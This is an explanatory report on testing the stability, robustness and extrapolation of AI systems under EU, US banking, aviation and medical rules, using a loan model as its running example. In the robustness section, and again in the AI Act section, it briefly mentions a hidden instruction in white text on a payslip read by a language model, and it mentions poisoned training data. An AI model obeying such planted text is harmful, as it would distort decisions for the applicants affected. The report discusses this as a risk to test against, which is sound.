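# Testing the stability, robustness and extrapolation of AI systems in regulated uses

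## What stability, robustness and extrapolation mean

Stability describes how an AI system behaves when someone reruns or retrains it. Robustness describes how it behaves when its input varies in ways that should make no difference, and extrapolation describes how it behaves on cases unlike its training data. Accuracy, the main figure usually reported, is the share of cases in a test set that the system gets right, and it doesn't measure any of these three properties.

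The gap matters most in regulated uses, meaning those in which someone must show an authority evidence about the system, or be able to, before or during use. Examples include medicine, banking and aviation. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues explain in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it and then monitor its performance in use. Good average performance is enough for a company sorting its own photographs, but a bank that has to defend a particular refusal needs to know whether the same applicant would have got the same answer on another day.

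### A loan model and its test score

Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 past loans, each showing the borrower's income, debts, job history, the amount borrowed and whether the borrower repaid. The lender trains a model on 40,000 of these records to predict repayment, and approves applicants who the model predicts will repay. It keeps the other 10,000 records out of training and uses them only to estimate the model's accuracy. These records are the held-out test set, and they are labelled, meaning that the lender already knows how each loan ended. The model predicts 9,000 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 90%.

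To expect 90% on next year's applicants as well, the lender has to assume that those applicants come from the same population as the test cases. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) states the usual form of this assumption, that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, a held-out set supports a guarantee about the model's error even when nobody can analyse its inner workings.

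This assumption is hard to meet in lending from the start, because repayment records exist only for people whom some lender approved, while applicants also include people no lender has approved. Populations also change over time. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a scorecard built on data with a high percentage of men, which the lender now applies to a customer base with a higher percentage of women. A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was trained or tested on and the one it is used on.

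### Stability

Stability means getting the same output for the same input when the lender runs the system again, retrains it or updates it. The output can change in any one of these cases without changing in the others.

A traditional scorecard is a fixed formula, so it gives the same result each time it is run on the same file. Suppose the lender instead uses an agent, a language model that carries out a task over several steps using software tools. The agent reads the payslips, queries a credit bureau and recommends a decision. Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so the agent can approve a file in the morning and refuse the same file in the afternoon. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.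 One agent with 90% accuracy might always mishandle the same tenth of the files, perhaps those of self-employed applicants, and the lender could send those to a human. Another might have a one-in-ten chance of mishandling any file, so the lender could not tell in advance which files to send.

If the lender draws another 40,000 records from the same pool and trains again, the new model will probably also score about 90%, but it may refuse different people. Two models that are each wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 test loans could disagree about anywhere from zero to 2,000 borrowers, depending on how much their errors overlap. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, since many training methods involve random choices, such as the order in which to process the records.

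*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) treats this as a problem of justification, because it is hard to explain a refusal to an applicant whom another, equally good model would have approved. It calls a case a "stable point" if every acceptable model gives the same decision on it. If few of the people selected are stable points, many of the selections depend on which model was chosen. Gayler's *Comment* describes a habit among credit scorers that guards against this. They tend to stay with modelling choices when similar choices give similar results, and to distrust a new technique that gives markedly different results.

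Replacing a model with a new version usually changes more than the training sample. The developer may add recent data, add input features or store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, measure the effect as predictive churn, the proportion of cases whose prediction differs between the old and new models. In their example, the new model raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. At best, it keeps every correct answer and fixes some mistakes, so 1% of predictions change. At worst, the old model's 10% of errors and the new model's 9% fall on entirely different people, so 19% change. For 10,000 applicants, the same one-point improvement could therefore alter between 100 and 1,900 decisions.

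Churn includes corrected errors as well as new ones, so the goal should not be zero churn. A lender that updates its model because the model refuses too many good borrowers wants some decisions to change. Stability alone also doesn't make a model good, since a model that approved everyone would be perfectly stable. However, according to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, evidence gathered on one configuration may no longer be valid once the model, its prompt or its tools change.

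### Robustness

A system is robust if its output stays right when the input or environment changes in ways that should not matter. Testers study robustness by making deliberate changes, called perturbations, to the input or environment and checking whether the output changes.

Many perturbations imitate accidents. A clerk mistypes the month in which an applicant started a job, a payslip scans badly, or the credit bureau returns its fields in a different order. None of this affects the applicant's ability to repay, so a correct approval should not change. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues add tool failures, such as time-outs, and rewordings of the same request.

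Adversarial changes come from someone who wants a particular result. A broker acting for hundreds of applicants might move balances between credit cards the day before applying or, if a language model reads the documents, hide an instruction in white text on a payslip. Testing with random typing errors shows how the system usually behaves, but can miss the rare change that an adversary is searching for. If one harmless-looking edit in 100,000 turns a refusal into an approval, a test with 1,000 random edits will miss it 99 times in 100. These weaknesses deserve attention even where an attack is unlikely. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats adversarial examples as part of ordinary robustness because they generally reflect a weakness of the model, with or without an attack.

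Deciding which changes "should not matter" takes judgement. One more dollar of income ought not to change a loan decision, but another $20,000 may well be a reason to change it. Any rule with a cut-off also has applicants so close to it that a single dollar changes the result, so no useful loan model is robust for every applicant against every change. Tamponi and colleagues therefore split the claim that a model is robust into "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance has to hold, and within what tolerance) and "robustness to what" (which changes it has to withstand). The claim cannot be checked unless it specifies both.

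Keeping the same output is also weaker than keeping the right one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a formula for the weaker property in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f(x) and f(x′) are the model's outputs for them, and δ and ε are small positive numbers. If the inputs differ by less than δ, the outputs must differ by less than ε. A loan model can meet this condition even when it wrongly refuses an applicant, as long as it still refuses after every small change to the applicant's file.

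### Extrapolation

Extrapolation means producing an output when the input or the answer lies outside what the training data covered. For example, a lender's model extrapolates when it assesses an applicant with an income of $250,000 if the highest income in its 40,000 training records is $180,000.

Whether the system should answer in such a case depends on its operational design domain, the written description of the conditions under which it is meant to work. The lender's might cover personal loans of $1,000 to $50,000 to residents of one country with incomes up to $300,000. EASA's version covers the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and allows the limits of one to depend on another. For example, the lender's domain might include loans above $30,000 only for people earning at least $60,000. Outside the domain, the system should often decline to answer and pass the file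 to a person. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction, classifying disturbances that the system should be able to handle under robustness and inputs that it cannot be expected to process meaningfully under a separate risk.

However, the domain and the training data can cover different ranges. The $250,000 applicant is inside the lender's written domain but outside its training range, so the lender has promised an answer where it has no examples.

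Correct answers can also fall outside the training range. This cannot happen when a model only predicts "repays" or "defaults", but lenders also estimate amounts, such as the money they would lose on a default. Suppose that loss is the debt minus whatever the lender recovers, and no loss in the training data exceeds $20,000. The data include a $50,000 debt with 60% recovered, a loss of $20,000, and a $20,000 debt with 10% recovered, a loss of $18,000. They don't include a $50,000 debt with 10% recovered, for which the correct answer is $45,000.

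Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tests of this situation in *TabularMath*. They turned mathematics problems into tables in which a program computes every answer, sorted the rows by answer and held out the top fifth. In the tables made from school-level problems, at a sample size of 128 rows, 96.2% of the held-out cases had answers above every training answer, yet 82.3% had every main input within its training range. A check for unusual inputs that looks at one column at a time would have let most of them through. The consequences can be severe for tree ensembles, a common type of model for tables. These models sort cases into groups and return a constant value for each group. Cheng and colleagues note that the four they tested cannot output a value above the largest training answer. A loss model of that type would predict $20,000 or less for the $45,000 loss.

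A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables and can predict on a new table without being trained on it. The lender supplies its past loans as worked examples alongside the new applications, so "training data" could mean either the pretraining tables or these examples. In *TabularMath*, the relevant range is that of the supplied examples, regardless of which tables the developer used in pretraining.

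Extrapolation and distribution shift can also occur separately. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from a tenth to a third, the population has shifted, even though every one of them may resemble someone in the training records. A single applicant unlike anyone in those records requires extrapolation but barely changes the population.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the lender compares two candidates and goes beyond the test set. The figures are invented, but nothing in them is contradictory:

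| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 10,000 held-out loans | 90% | 90% |
| Decisions that change when the same files go in twice | 0% | 2% |
| Decisions that change after retraining on a new sample | 12% | 5% |
| Accuracy on the same loans after small typing errors | 89% | 78% |
| Accuracy on incomes above the training range | 60% | 85% |

Neither model is better overall. Model A gives identical results when rerun on the same input, and typing errors have little effect on it, but retraining changes many of its decisions and it performs badly on high earners. Model B has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A lender that retrains every month and serves wealthy clients might reasonably prefer B, provided it corrects typing errors in its data first.

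A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on shared tests. If it used accuracy alone, it would show A and B as tied. Even without ties, a ranking depends on what it measures. *TabReliBench* (2026) compared its results for tabular foundation models with the TabArena leaderboard and found largely the same models at the top, though several traded positions. On TabReliBench's own datasets, LimiX-2 had the best average rank for accuracy, while TabPFNv3.5 led on the Brier score, which grades the probabilities a model assigns and not only its final choice.

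### The same words with other meanings

Sources define these terms differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, defines stability in its robustness guide as controlled change in the output when the inputs vary, which this section calls robustness to small input changes. A model could fully meet that definition and still reverse a tenth of its decisions at every retraining. In learning theory, stability concerns retraining. Kim and Barber, for example, ask how far predictions move when one case is removed from the training data. EASA uses "stability" for both, adding "of the model" or "of the learning algorithm" to distinguish them.

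In credit scoring, "population stability" means that applicants' characteristics still follow the distribution they had when the lender fitted the model. The term doesn't describe the model's behaviour. *Credit Scoring for Micro-Loans* (2019) calls a score stable if it resists measurement noise, is similar for similar people and stays steady over time, which mixes robustness with stability. Tamponi and colleagues found computer-vision researchers using "robustness" even to mean accuracy on held-out test sets.

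From here on, the words keep the meanings defined above, whatever a source calls the property. The main translations are these:

| Source | Its term | What it describes | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency | Similar behaviour when the same agent repeats a task | Stability, same model run again |
| Kim and Barber | Algorithmic stability | Little change after removing a training case | Stability, retraining |
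| EASA | Stability of the learning algorithm | Little change after altering the training data | Stability, retraining |
| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Predictive churn | Predictions that differ after an update | Instability, new version |
| EASA | Stability of the model | Little change in output after a small change in input | Robustness |
| AESIA | Stability | Controlled change in output as inputs vary | Robustness |
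| EASA | Robustness | Performance under all foreseeable conditions, including data unlike the training set | Robustness and extrapolation |

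## What regulators and standards ask for

Most official texts on AI in regulated uses mention robustness, but few address whether a system gives the same answer when it is rerun or retrained. The main texts from the EU, US bank regulators, aviation and medicine set no numerical pass marks for stability, robustness or extrapolation, and leave the company that builds or uses the system to choose them.

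The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act, and AESIA's robustness guide gives practical steps for complying with it. US bank regulators issued guidance on models in 2011 (SR 11-7) and replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). EASA has published guidance on machine learning in aviation, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published several documents on AI in medical devices and drug applications.

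| Text | Stability | Robustness | Extrapolation | Test or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 and recital 75 | Only as steady performance over time | Named | Recital suggests stopping outside set limits | Neither |
| AESIA's guide | Partly, through matching test and production environments | Named | Detecting use outside the intended domain | Example tests; provider sets pass marks |
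| SR 11-7 (2011) | Named, but partly in the sense of robustness | Named | Trying extreme inputs | Kinds of test; no pass mark |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Not by name | Not by name | Extra analysis before a new use | Example tests; bank sets thresholds |
| EASA's guidance | Named, including for retraining | Named | Through the operational design domain | Properties to verify; applicant sets values |
| FDA guidance | Through plans for updates | Mainly through results for patient groups | Through the intended use | Company proposes criteria; FDA reviews them |

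### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, the sorting of job applications, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. *Article 15*, as published by the Commission, requires such systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

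The sentence applies "consistently" to the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and doesn't clearly apply it to individual decisions. A lender that retrains its model every month could keep the model's accuracy at 90% all year even if each retraining reversed 12% of its decisions. On a literal reading, that model performs consistently, even though the March version could refuse an applicant whom the February version would have approved.

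The article covers robustness in more detail. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by contact with people or other systems. For the lender, that would include a clerk's typing error and a time-out at the credit bureau. The article suggests backup systems as one solution. It also covers systems that keep learning in use, whose biased outputs can influence their own future inputs. For example, a loan model that wrongly refuses most taxi drivers will receive few repayment records from them, so later training gives it little chance to correct the mistake.

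A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs both require resilience against disruptions to performance. The division still matters in practice, since a blurred payslip falls under the robustness paragraph and a payslip with hidden instructions in white text falls under the cybersecurity one. Since a 2026 amendment, a provider can rely on compliance with another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, as evidence that it meets the cybersecurity requirements, but there is no equivalent for robustness.

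The Act addresses extrapolation only indirectly. Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, says that technical solutions "may include" a way for the system to stop safely when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. This resembles an operational design domain with an automatic stop. Recitals help to interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. Such a stop also wouldn't be triggered by the applicant with a $250,000 income, which is inside the written domain but outside the training range.

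Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Neither article specifies how to measure robustness, but Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

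The Act reasonably leaves the level open, since the same article covers exam scoring and surgical robots, and no single percentage would make sense for both. But the word "appropriate" gives providers and authorities little help in deciding whether a provider has tested enough. The Act relies on technical standards to fill that gap.

### New dates and an unfinished standard

High-risk systems don't have to meet Article 15 yet. JRC, the Commission's research centre, describes the original plan, with a first group of duties starting in August 2026 and a second a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, the new dates are:

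- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices.

The first group therefore gained 16 months and the second 12. Systems intended for public authorities can have until August 2030.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden of compliance partly to late standards, and also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of supporting measures, but the final law sets fixed dates. These help providers plan, but the duty to be robust may now take effect before there is an agreed European standard for demonstrating robustness.

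Such a standard would be voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is responsible for the work. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had just dealt with the last comments on a draft called prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", and was about to send it to the Commission, before a public enquiry. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight.

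By July this arrangement was no longer in place. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness. Both topics returned in August. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness.

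The committee is splitting accuracy and robustness into separate parts, most likely so that each part covers one subject. The European Commission's *General FAQ* shows that the Commission had asked for separate accuracy and robustness specifications from the start. The split helps anyone who cares about robustness, because a provider will find it harder to present a good accuracy result as compliance with a combined standard.

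The renumbering can also mislead readers. AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, describes prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but that number now belongs to the transparency text. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, with a draft dated January 2027, although the accompanying summary is about transparency. Anyone who orders that draft to learn about robustness testing will probably get the transparency text instead.

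Part 5 has just under 16 months from its opening to the first deadline. That may be enough, because the February draft already covered robustness and the committee can reuse it. The last stages can also go quickly. ETUC reported that the quality management standard in the same programme had failed its vote in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet Portail Qualité listed it as published by July. Robustness may take longer, since the committee has to agree on technical tests as well as management procedures.

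Even a standard published on time might not tell the lender what to test. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission's request called for at least a range of technical options that providers could choose from according to a system's purpose. They found that the planned standards, written to apply across all sectors, were not that detailed. They say that which tests make sense depends on the use, the data and the model. For example, a lender reading scanned payslips should test blurred scans, while one using only typed forms should test mistyped figures. They propose layering more specific standards on top of the general ones.

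This criticism dates from 2025, before the split, but it may well apply to the new projects too. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 4 describes a document that is "not specific to any particular sector". The counterargument is that the committee is already late with one general text and would be even later with a dozen specialised ones.

### Changing 5% of the words in a complaint

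AESIA wrote its guide for this interval. The guide isn't legally binding, but it gives more practical detail on robustness than the Act does. It recommends that a provider decide which properties matter and how to measure them, plan and run experiments, compare the results with the chosen criteria, and repeat the process until the system meets those criteria.

One of its examples is a system that sorts complaints into true and false. Particular words could cause the system to misclassify a complaint. Classing a true complaint as false is the more serious mistake, because the complaint might then not be handled properly. The provider takes equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false, and a broad list of general Spanish words. It then creates new versions of each complaint with a random 5% of the words changed, and studies how sensitive the system's answers are to the changes.

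The example doesn't give a pass mark or say how many versions to make, and the number of versions affects whether the test finds a problem. Suppose a complaint has 200 words, so each version changes ten of them, and the system's answer depends on a single word. Each version then has a 5% chance of replacing that word. One version per complaint would usually miss the problem, but 50 versions would have a 92% chance of replacing the word at least once.

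Words that cause errors when added are much harder to find. If the list has 10,000 words and only one of them makes the system label a true complaint "false", ten random replacements will include that word in about one of every 1,000 versions. The provider would need to test roughly 700 versions of a complaint for an even chance of seeing the failure.

Some changes will also alter a complaint's meaning. Replacing "stole" with "borrowed" changes one word in 200, but the complaint may no longer describe a crime, so the right answer could change too. Unless someone checks the altered complaints, the provider can't tell whether the system's answer should have changed.

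AESIA calls this kind of test local because it checks inputs close to particular cases. In its other example, a classifier should still recognise a car after the photograph is rotated by 5 degrees. Passing that test shows nothing about other photographs. A global property has to hold for every valid input. According to the guide, providers of high-risk systems should verify both local and global properties. It refers them to methods including those in ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks.

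The guide's second example shows why that request is demanding. A company is building a system to help decide which employees to promote. Its designers choose the properties to test, set a threshold for each and prepare separate test data, but they cannot find a suitable formal method (one based on mathematical proof). They use statistical and empirical tests instead. These can give good evidence about the cases tested and similar ones, but they can't guarantee that a property holds for every possible employee.

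The designers analyse the results partly with AUC, which here is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen employee who deserves promotion above a randomly chosen one who doesn't. AUC is useful for comparing overall performance before and after a perturbation, but it can miss changes that matter to individuals. If two deserving employees swap places in the ranking, the AUC stays the same, even when the cut-off for promotion lies between them and one gains a promotion while the other loses it.

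The guide covers stability, as defined in this reference, in less detail, but one recommendation is directly relevant. Providers should check the effect of moving a model to its production computers, which can change the order of calculations or the precision of the numbers, and should keep the test and production environments identical. For the lender, this would help prevent an applicant near the cut-off from passing in testing and failing in production.

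AESIA also says the provider should give the organisation using the system a way to monitor the system's robustness metrics after the first release, with documented limits for each metric. If the system falls below a guaranteed level and the provider can't restore that level, the provider should correct the documentation and notify the users.

### US bank guidance before and after 2026

The 2011 letter, SR 11-7, was unusually explicit about these properties. It said that model testing includes checking accuracy, demonstrating that the model is robust and stable, and evaluating its behaviour over a range of input values. It also recommended trying extreme inputs to find the limits within which a model works. This is close to testing extrapolation, although an extreme value can still lie inside the range of the training data.

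The letter recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a bank makes small changes to a model's inputs and internal parameters and checks that the output stays within an expected range. It treated an unexpectedly large change in output as a possible sign that the model was "unstable", but this report calls the test one of robustness when the changes are to the inputs. A bank could pass it without ever retraining its model on a second sample of loans. The letter set no numerical limits.

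SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it with the two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its passages on testing, validation and monitoring don't mention robustness or stability by name. Under the guidance, testing "may include" out-of-sample and out-of-time tests, comparisons of alternative assumptions and methods, and a critical look at the data.

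An out-of-sample test uses held-out cases, like the lender's 10,000 loans. An out-of-time test uses cases from a different period, usually a later one. The lender might train on loans made from 2020 to 2023 and test on those made in 2024. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, something has changed, perhaps the mix of applicants or the state of the economy. This is useful evidence about distribution shift, but it doesn't show whether a retrained model would refuse different people or how a typing error would affect a decision.

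Other parts of SR 26-2 come closer to covering the missing properties. Comparing alternative methods can expose instability if the bank looks at individual decisions as well as total accuracy. The regulators also advise further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use, such as applying a personal-loan model to small businesses. They expect banks to monitor whether a model still works as products, clients and markets change, using performance thresholds each bank sets itself.

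SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. A footnote leaves open the possibility of action where poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The 2011 letter was also guidance, but the new text is more explicit about its limits and less specific about what to test.

Regulators argue for flexibility because similar models can carry different risks at different banks. One bank may use a model to choose who gets an advertising letter, while another uses a similar one to approve mortgages. A rule that no more than 5% of decisions may change after retraining would be needlessly strict for the letters and perhaps too lenient for the mortgages. SR 26-2 therefore ties the depth of testing to the model's complexity, purpose and effect on the business. It also calls for "effective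 challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed.

This argument is persuasive against a single universal threshold, but much weaker against naming the properties. The regulators could have kept the 2011 advice to show that a model is robust and stable, and still let each bank choose its tests and limits. Under the current guidance, a bank can follow the listed examples, produce good out-of-time results and never measure how many decisions change when it retrains its model. Two banks that do measure this can set limits of 2% and 12% and both comply. Banks also set their thresholds to protect their own objectives first. If a model makes the same number of wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances each month, the bank's accounts may look steady even though the people affected keep changing.

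SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers the lender's traditional scorecard but not its payslip-reading agent. Banks have to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management. The exclusion is understandable, because guidance written for today's agents could soon be out of date, but the excluded systems are the ones most likely to give different answers to the same file.

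A bank that buys a model may not receive the vendor's code, data or method. It can still feed altered applications into the model and watch the results, but it usually can't retrain the model. SR 26-2 says that the same principles apply to vendor products and that banks should validate them. According to A&O Shearman, the amended AI Act requires the original provider of a high-risk system to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing when a second company modifies the system and becomes its legal provider.

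### Aviation

The AI Act affects aviation through the sector's own rules. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission already had to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when making certain rules under the civil aviation regulation. The 2026 amendment extends that duty to more parts of that regulation but leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

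EASA's guidance on machine learning covers the three properties in more detail than the AI Act or the bank guidance. A company seeking approval has to define the operational design domain and show that its data cover it. It then analyses whether the learning algorithm produces similar models when the training data change, and verifies that the trained model responds steadily to small input changes and performs acceptably in adverse conditions. In operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs are still inside the domain. EASA treats retraining and small input changes as separate checks, so a good result on one can't replace the other.

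EASA gives a formula for small input changes but no general values for its two limits, δ and ε. The applicant has to justify the values it chooses, based on the system's function and the consequences of failure. A ten-metre error might be harmless when estimating a distant aircraft's position but disastrous when estimating height just before landing.

In November 2025 EASA began turning this approach into formal rules by publishing a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for comment. The proposal set out general specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of complying with them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to the different branches of aviation.

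### Medicine

In the United States, the FDA comes closest to addressing stability in the guidance it finalised in December 2024 on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

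How much this helps stability depends on the acceptance criteria. Suppose a manufacturer promises only that an updated cancer detector will find at least 90% of cancers and won't raise more false alarms. The new version could meet both conditions and still miss cancers that the old one found, as long as it finds enough others. A criterion for predictive churn, with a review of patients whom only the old version diagnosed correctly, would reveal these missed cancers.

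For devices more generally, draft guidance from January 2025 recommends validating on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and reporting results for relevant groups of patients. It also discusses monitoring after release. Results by group can reveal a weakness that an average hides, such as poor performance on images from one type of scanner, but they don't show whether the system's output would change if the same patient were scanned twice.

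In a second draft from the same month, the FDA covers AI that produces evidence for decisions about drugs. It asks the company to define the question the model will help to answer and the model's exact role, and then to match the amount of evidence to the risk. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. One example is a model that predicts which patients can safely go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Another is a model that checks how full the vials are on a production line, where the manufacturer also tests a sample independently. The first needs much stronger evidence, because the model's prediction alone determines who goes without hospital monitoring. The company proposes the tests and performance measures in a plan that it can discuss with the FDA before carrying it out.

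## Why a test set can establish accuracy but not these properties

Regulators mostly leave the choice of tests to the company, and nearly every company already uses a held-out test set. This works well for accuracy, because accuracy is an average over a population that the company can sample. The effects of retraining, worst-case behaviour and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs are harder to test. For each of these, mathematicians have shown that a tester can often learn very little without making assumptions about the model.

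### Accuracy is an average

Suppose the lender's model is right about a share p of all applicants. Nobody knows p, but the lender can draw m applicants at random and calculate the share p̂ that the model gets right. A bound published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963 limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²)

For 95% confidence, the lender sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / (2m)). With 1,000 test cases, t is 0.043. If the model gets 900 of them right, its true accuracy is between 85.7% and 94.3%, at 95% confidence. With the lender's full 10,000 test cases, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points.

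The bound holds for any model, so a scorecard with ten weights and a neural network with a billion need the same number of test cases. It is also conservative. For a model with accuracy near 90%, the standard approximation gives a narrower margin of about 1.9 points from 1,000 cases.

However, the bound assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one population and that the lender did not use them to choose the model. If the lender tries 200 models on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, part of that model's score is probably luck.

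The same method works for one kind of stability. To estimate how often its payslip-reading agent gives different decisions on the same file, the lender can run 1,000 randomly chosen files through it twice and count the files whose decisions differ. The proportion is another average, so Hoeffding's bound applies. The lender can also rerun a single file. If 300 independent runs all give the same decision, the chance of a different one is below 1% per run, at 95% confidence. For both tests, the vendor has to leave the system unchanged, and the agent must not store its first answer and repeat it. The only other requirement is that the lender pay for the extra runs.

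### Stability after retraining

Retraining is harder to test because each training set produces only one model, no matter how many test cases the lender tries on it. The lender needs many training sets to see how much the resulting models vary.

Kim and Barber study a modest version of the problem, in which only one training record changes. Take the lender's other model, which estimates how much money it would lose on a loan. The lender trains it on n records, removes one record, trains it again with the same random choices, and compares the two estimates for a new applicant. The training procedure is (ε, δ)-stable if

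P(|f_n(X) − f_{n−1}(X)| > ε) ≤ δ

Here f_n and f_{n−1} are the models trained with and without the extra record, and X is the new applicant. With ε = $500 and δ = 0.1, removing one loan may change the estimate by more than $500 in at most 10% of cases.

Kim and Barber ask whether a tester can certify by experiment alone that a training procedure is stable. In this black-box test, the tester can run the procedure as often as they like, on real, resampled or invented data, and look at the predictions, but can't use any knowledge of how the procedure works. For every unstable procedure, the chance of wrongly certifying it must be at most α.

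A test that never certified anything would meet that condition, so what matters is its power, the chance that it certifies a procedure that really is stable. Kim and Barber proved that for every such test

power ≤ α·((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^κ

with a maximum of 1. In this formula, δ* is the true probability of a large change, which the tester doesn't know, and κ is roughly the amount of available data divided by the size of the training set. The table takes α = δ = 0.1 and the most favourable case, δ* = 0, in which large changes never happen.

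| κ | Records needed if the model trains on 40,000 | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 400,000 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 800,000 | 0.82 |
| 22 | 880,000 | 1.00 |

If the lender has 50,000 records in total, κ is 1.25 and the highest possible power is still only 0.11. Certifying procedures at random 10% of the time would give a power of 0.10.

A simple test that reaches the limit helps explain these figures. Suppose the lender has enough data for 20 separate training sets, each with a new applicant to try. For each set, it trains with and without one record and checks whether the applicant's estimate moves by more than $500. A procedure that is unstable just over 10% of the time would still produce a clean result, with no such change in any of the 20 sets, about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). To keep its rate of false certificates at 10%, the lender can therefore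 issue a certificate after only 82% of clean results. With 22 sets, an unstable procedure would produce a clean result less than 10% of the time, so the lender can issue a certificate after every clean result.

Kim and Barber show that resampling the same records or simulating new ones can't improve on this. The requirements grow quickly for a stricter certificate. With δ = 0.01, the lender would need about 9 million records before the limit on power disappeared. The procedure also has to be much more stable than the certificate requires. If large changes happen 5% of the time, a test for δ = 0.1 has a power of at most 0.29 even at κ = 20.

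### A flaw that the records don't reveal

The proof compares the lender's procedure with a nearly identical one that has a hidden flaw. Whenever the training set contains exactly 40,000 records and one of them shows a loss of exactly $7,312.48, the flawed procedure shifts all its estimates by more than $500. Removing any one record leaves 39,999, so the shift no longer occurs.

Suppose that one loan in 380,000 has this exact loss. A training set of 40,000 then includes at least one such loan about 10% of the time, which is enough to make the procedure unstable. But the lender's 50,000 records have an 88% chance of including none, and the lender has no reason to try this amount in its experiments. If neither the records nor the experiments include such a loan, the flawed procedure and the sound one give the same results. Since a valid test may certify the flawed procedure at most 10% of the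 time, it can't certify the sound one more than about 11% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.88).

The original proof relies on data that can take infinitely many values, so that there is always one the tester never tries, but real loan amounts come in whole cents. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to data of any kind and adds a limit on computing. If the tester can train on at most B records in total, counting every run, the power is at most α·((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(B/n). With the values in the table, a tester limited to ten full training runs has a power of at most 0.29, even with unlimited data. Ten runs take very little computing for a scorecard, but they could be infeasible for a large language model.

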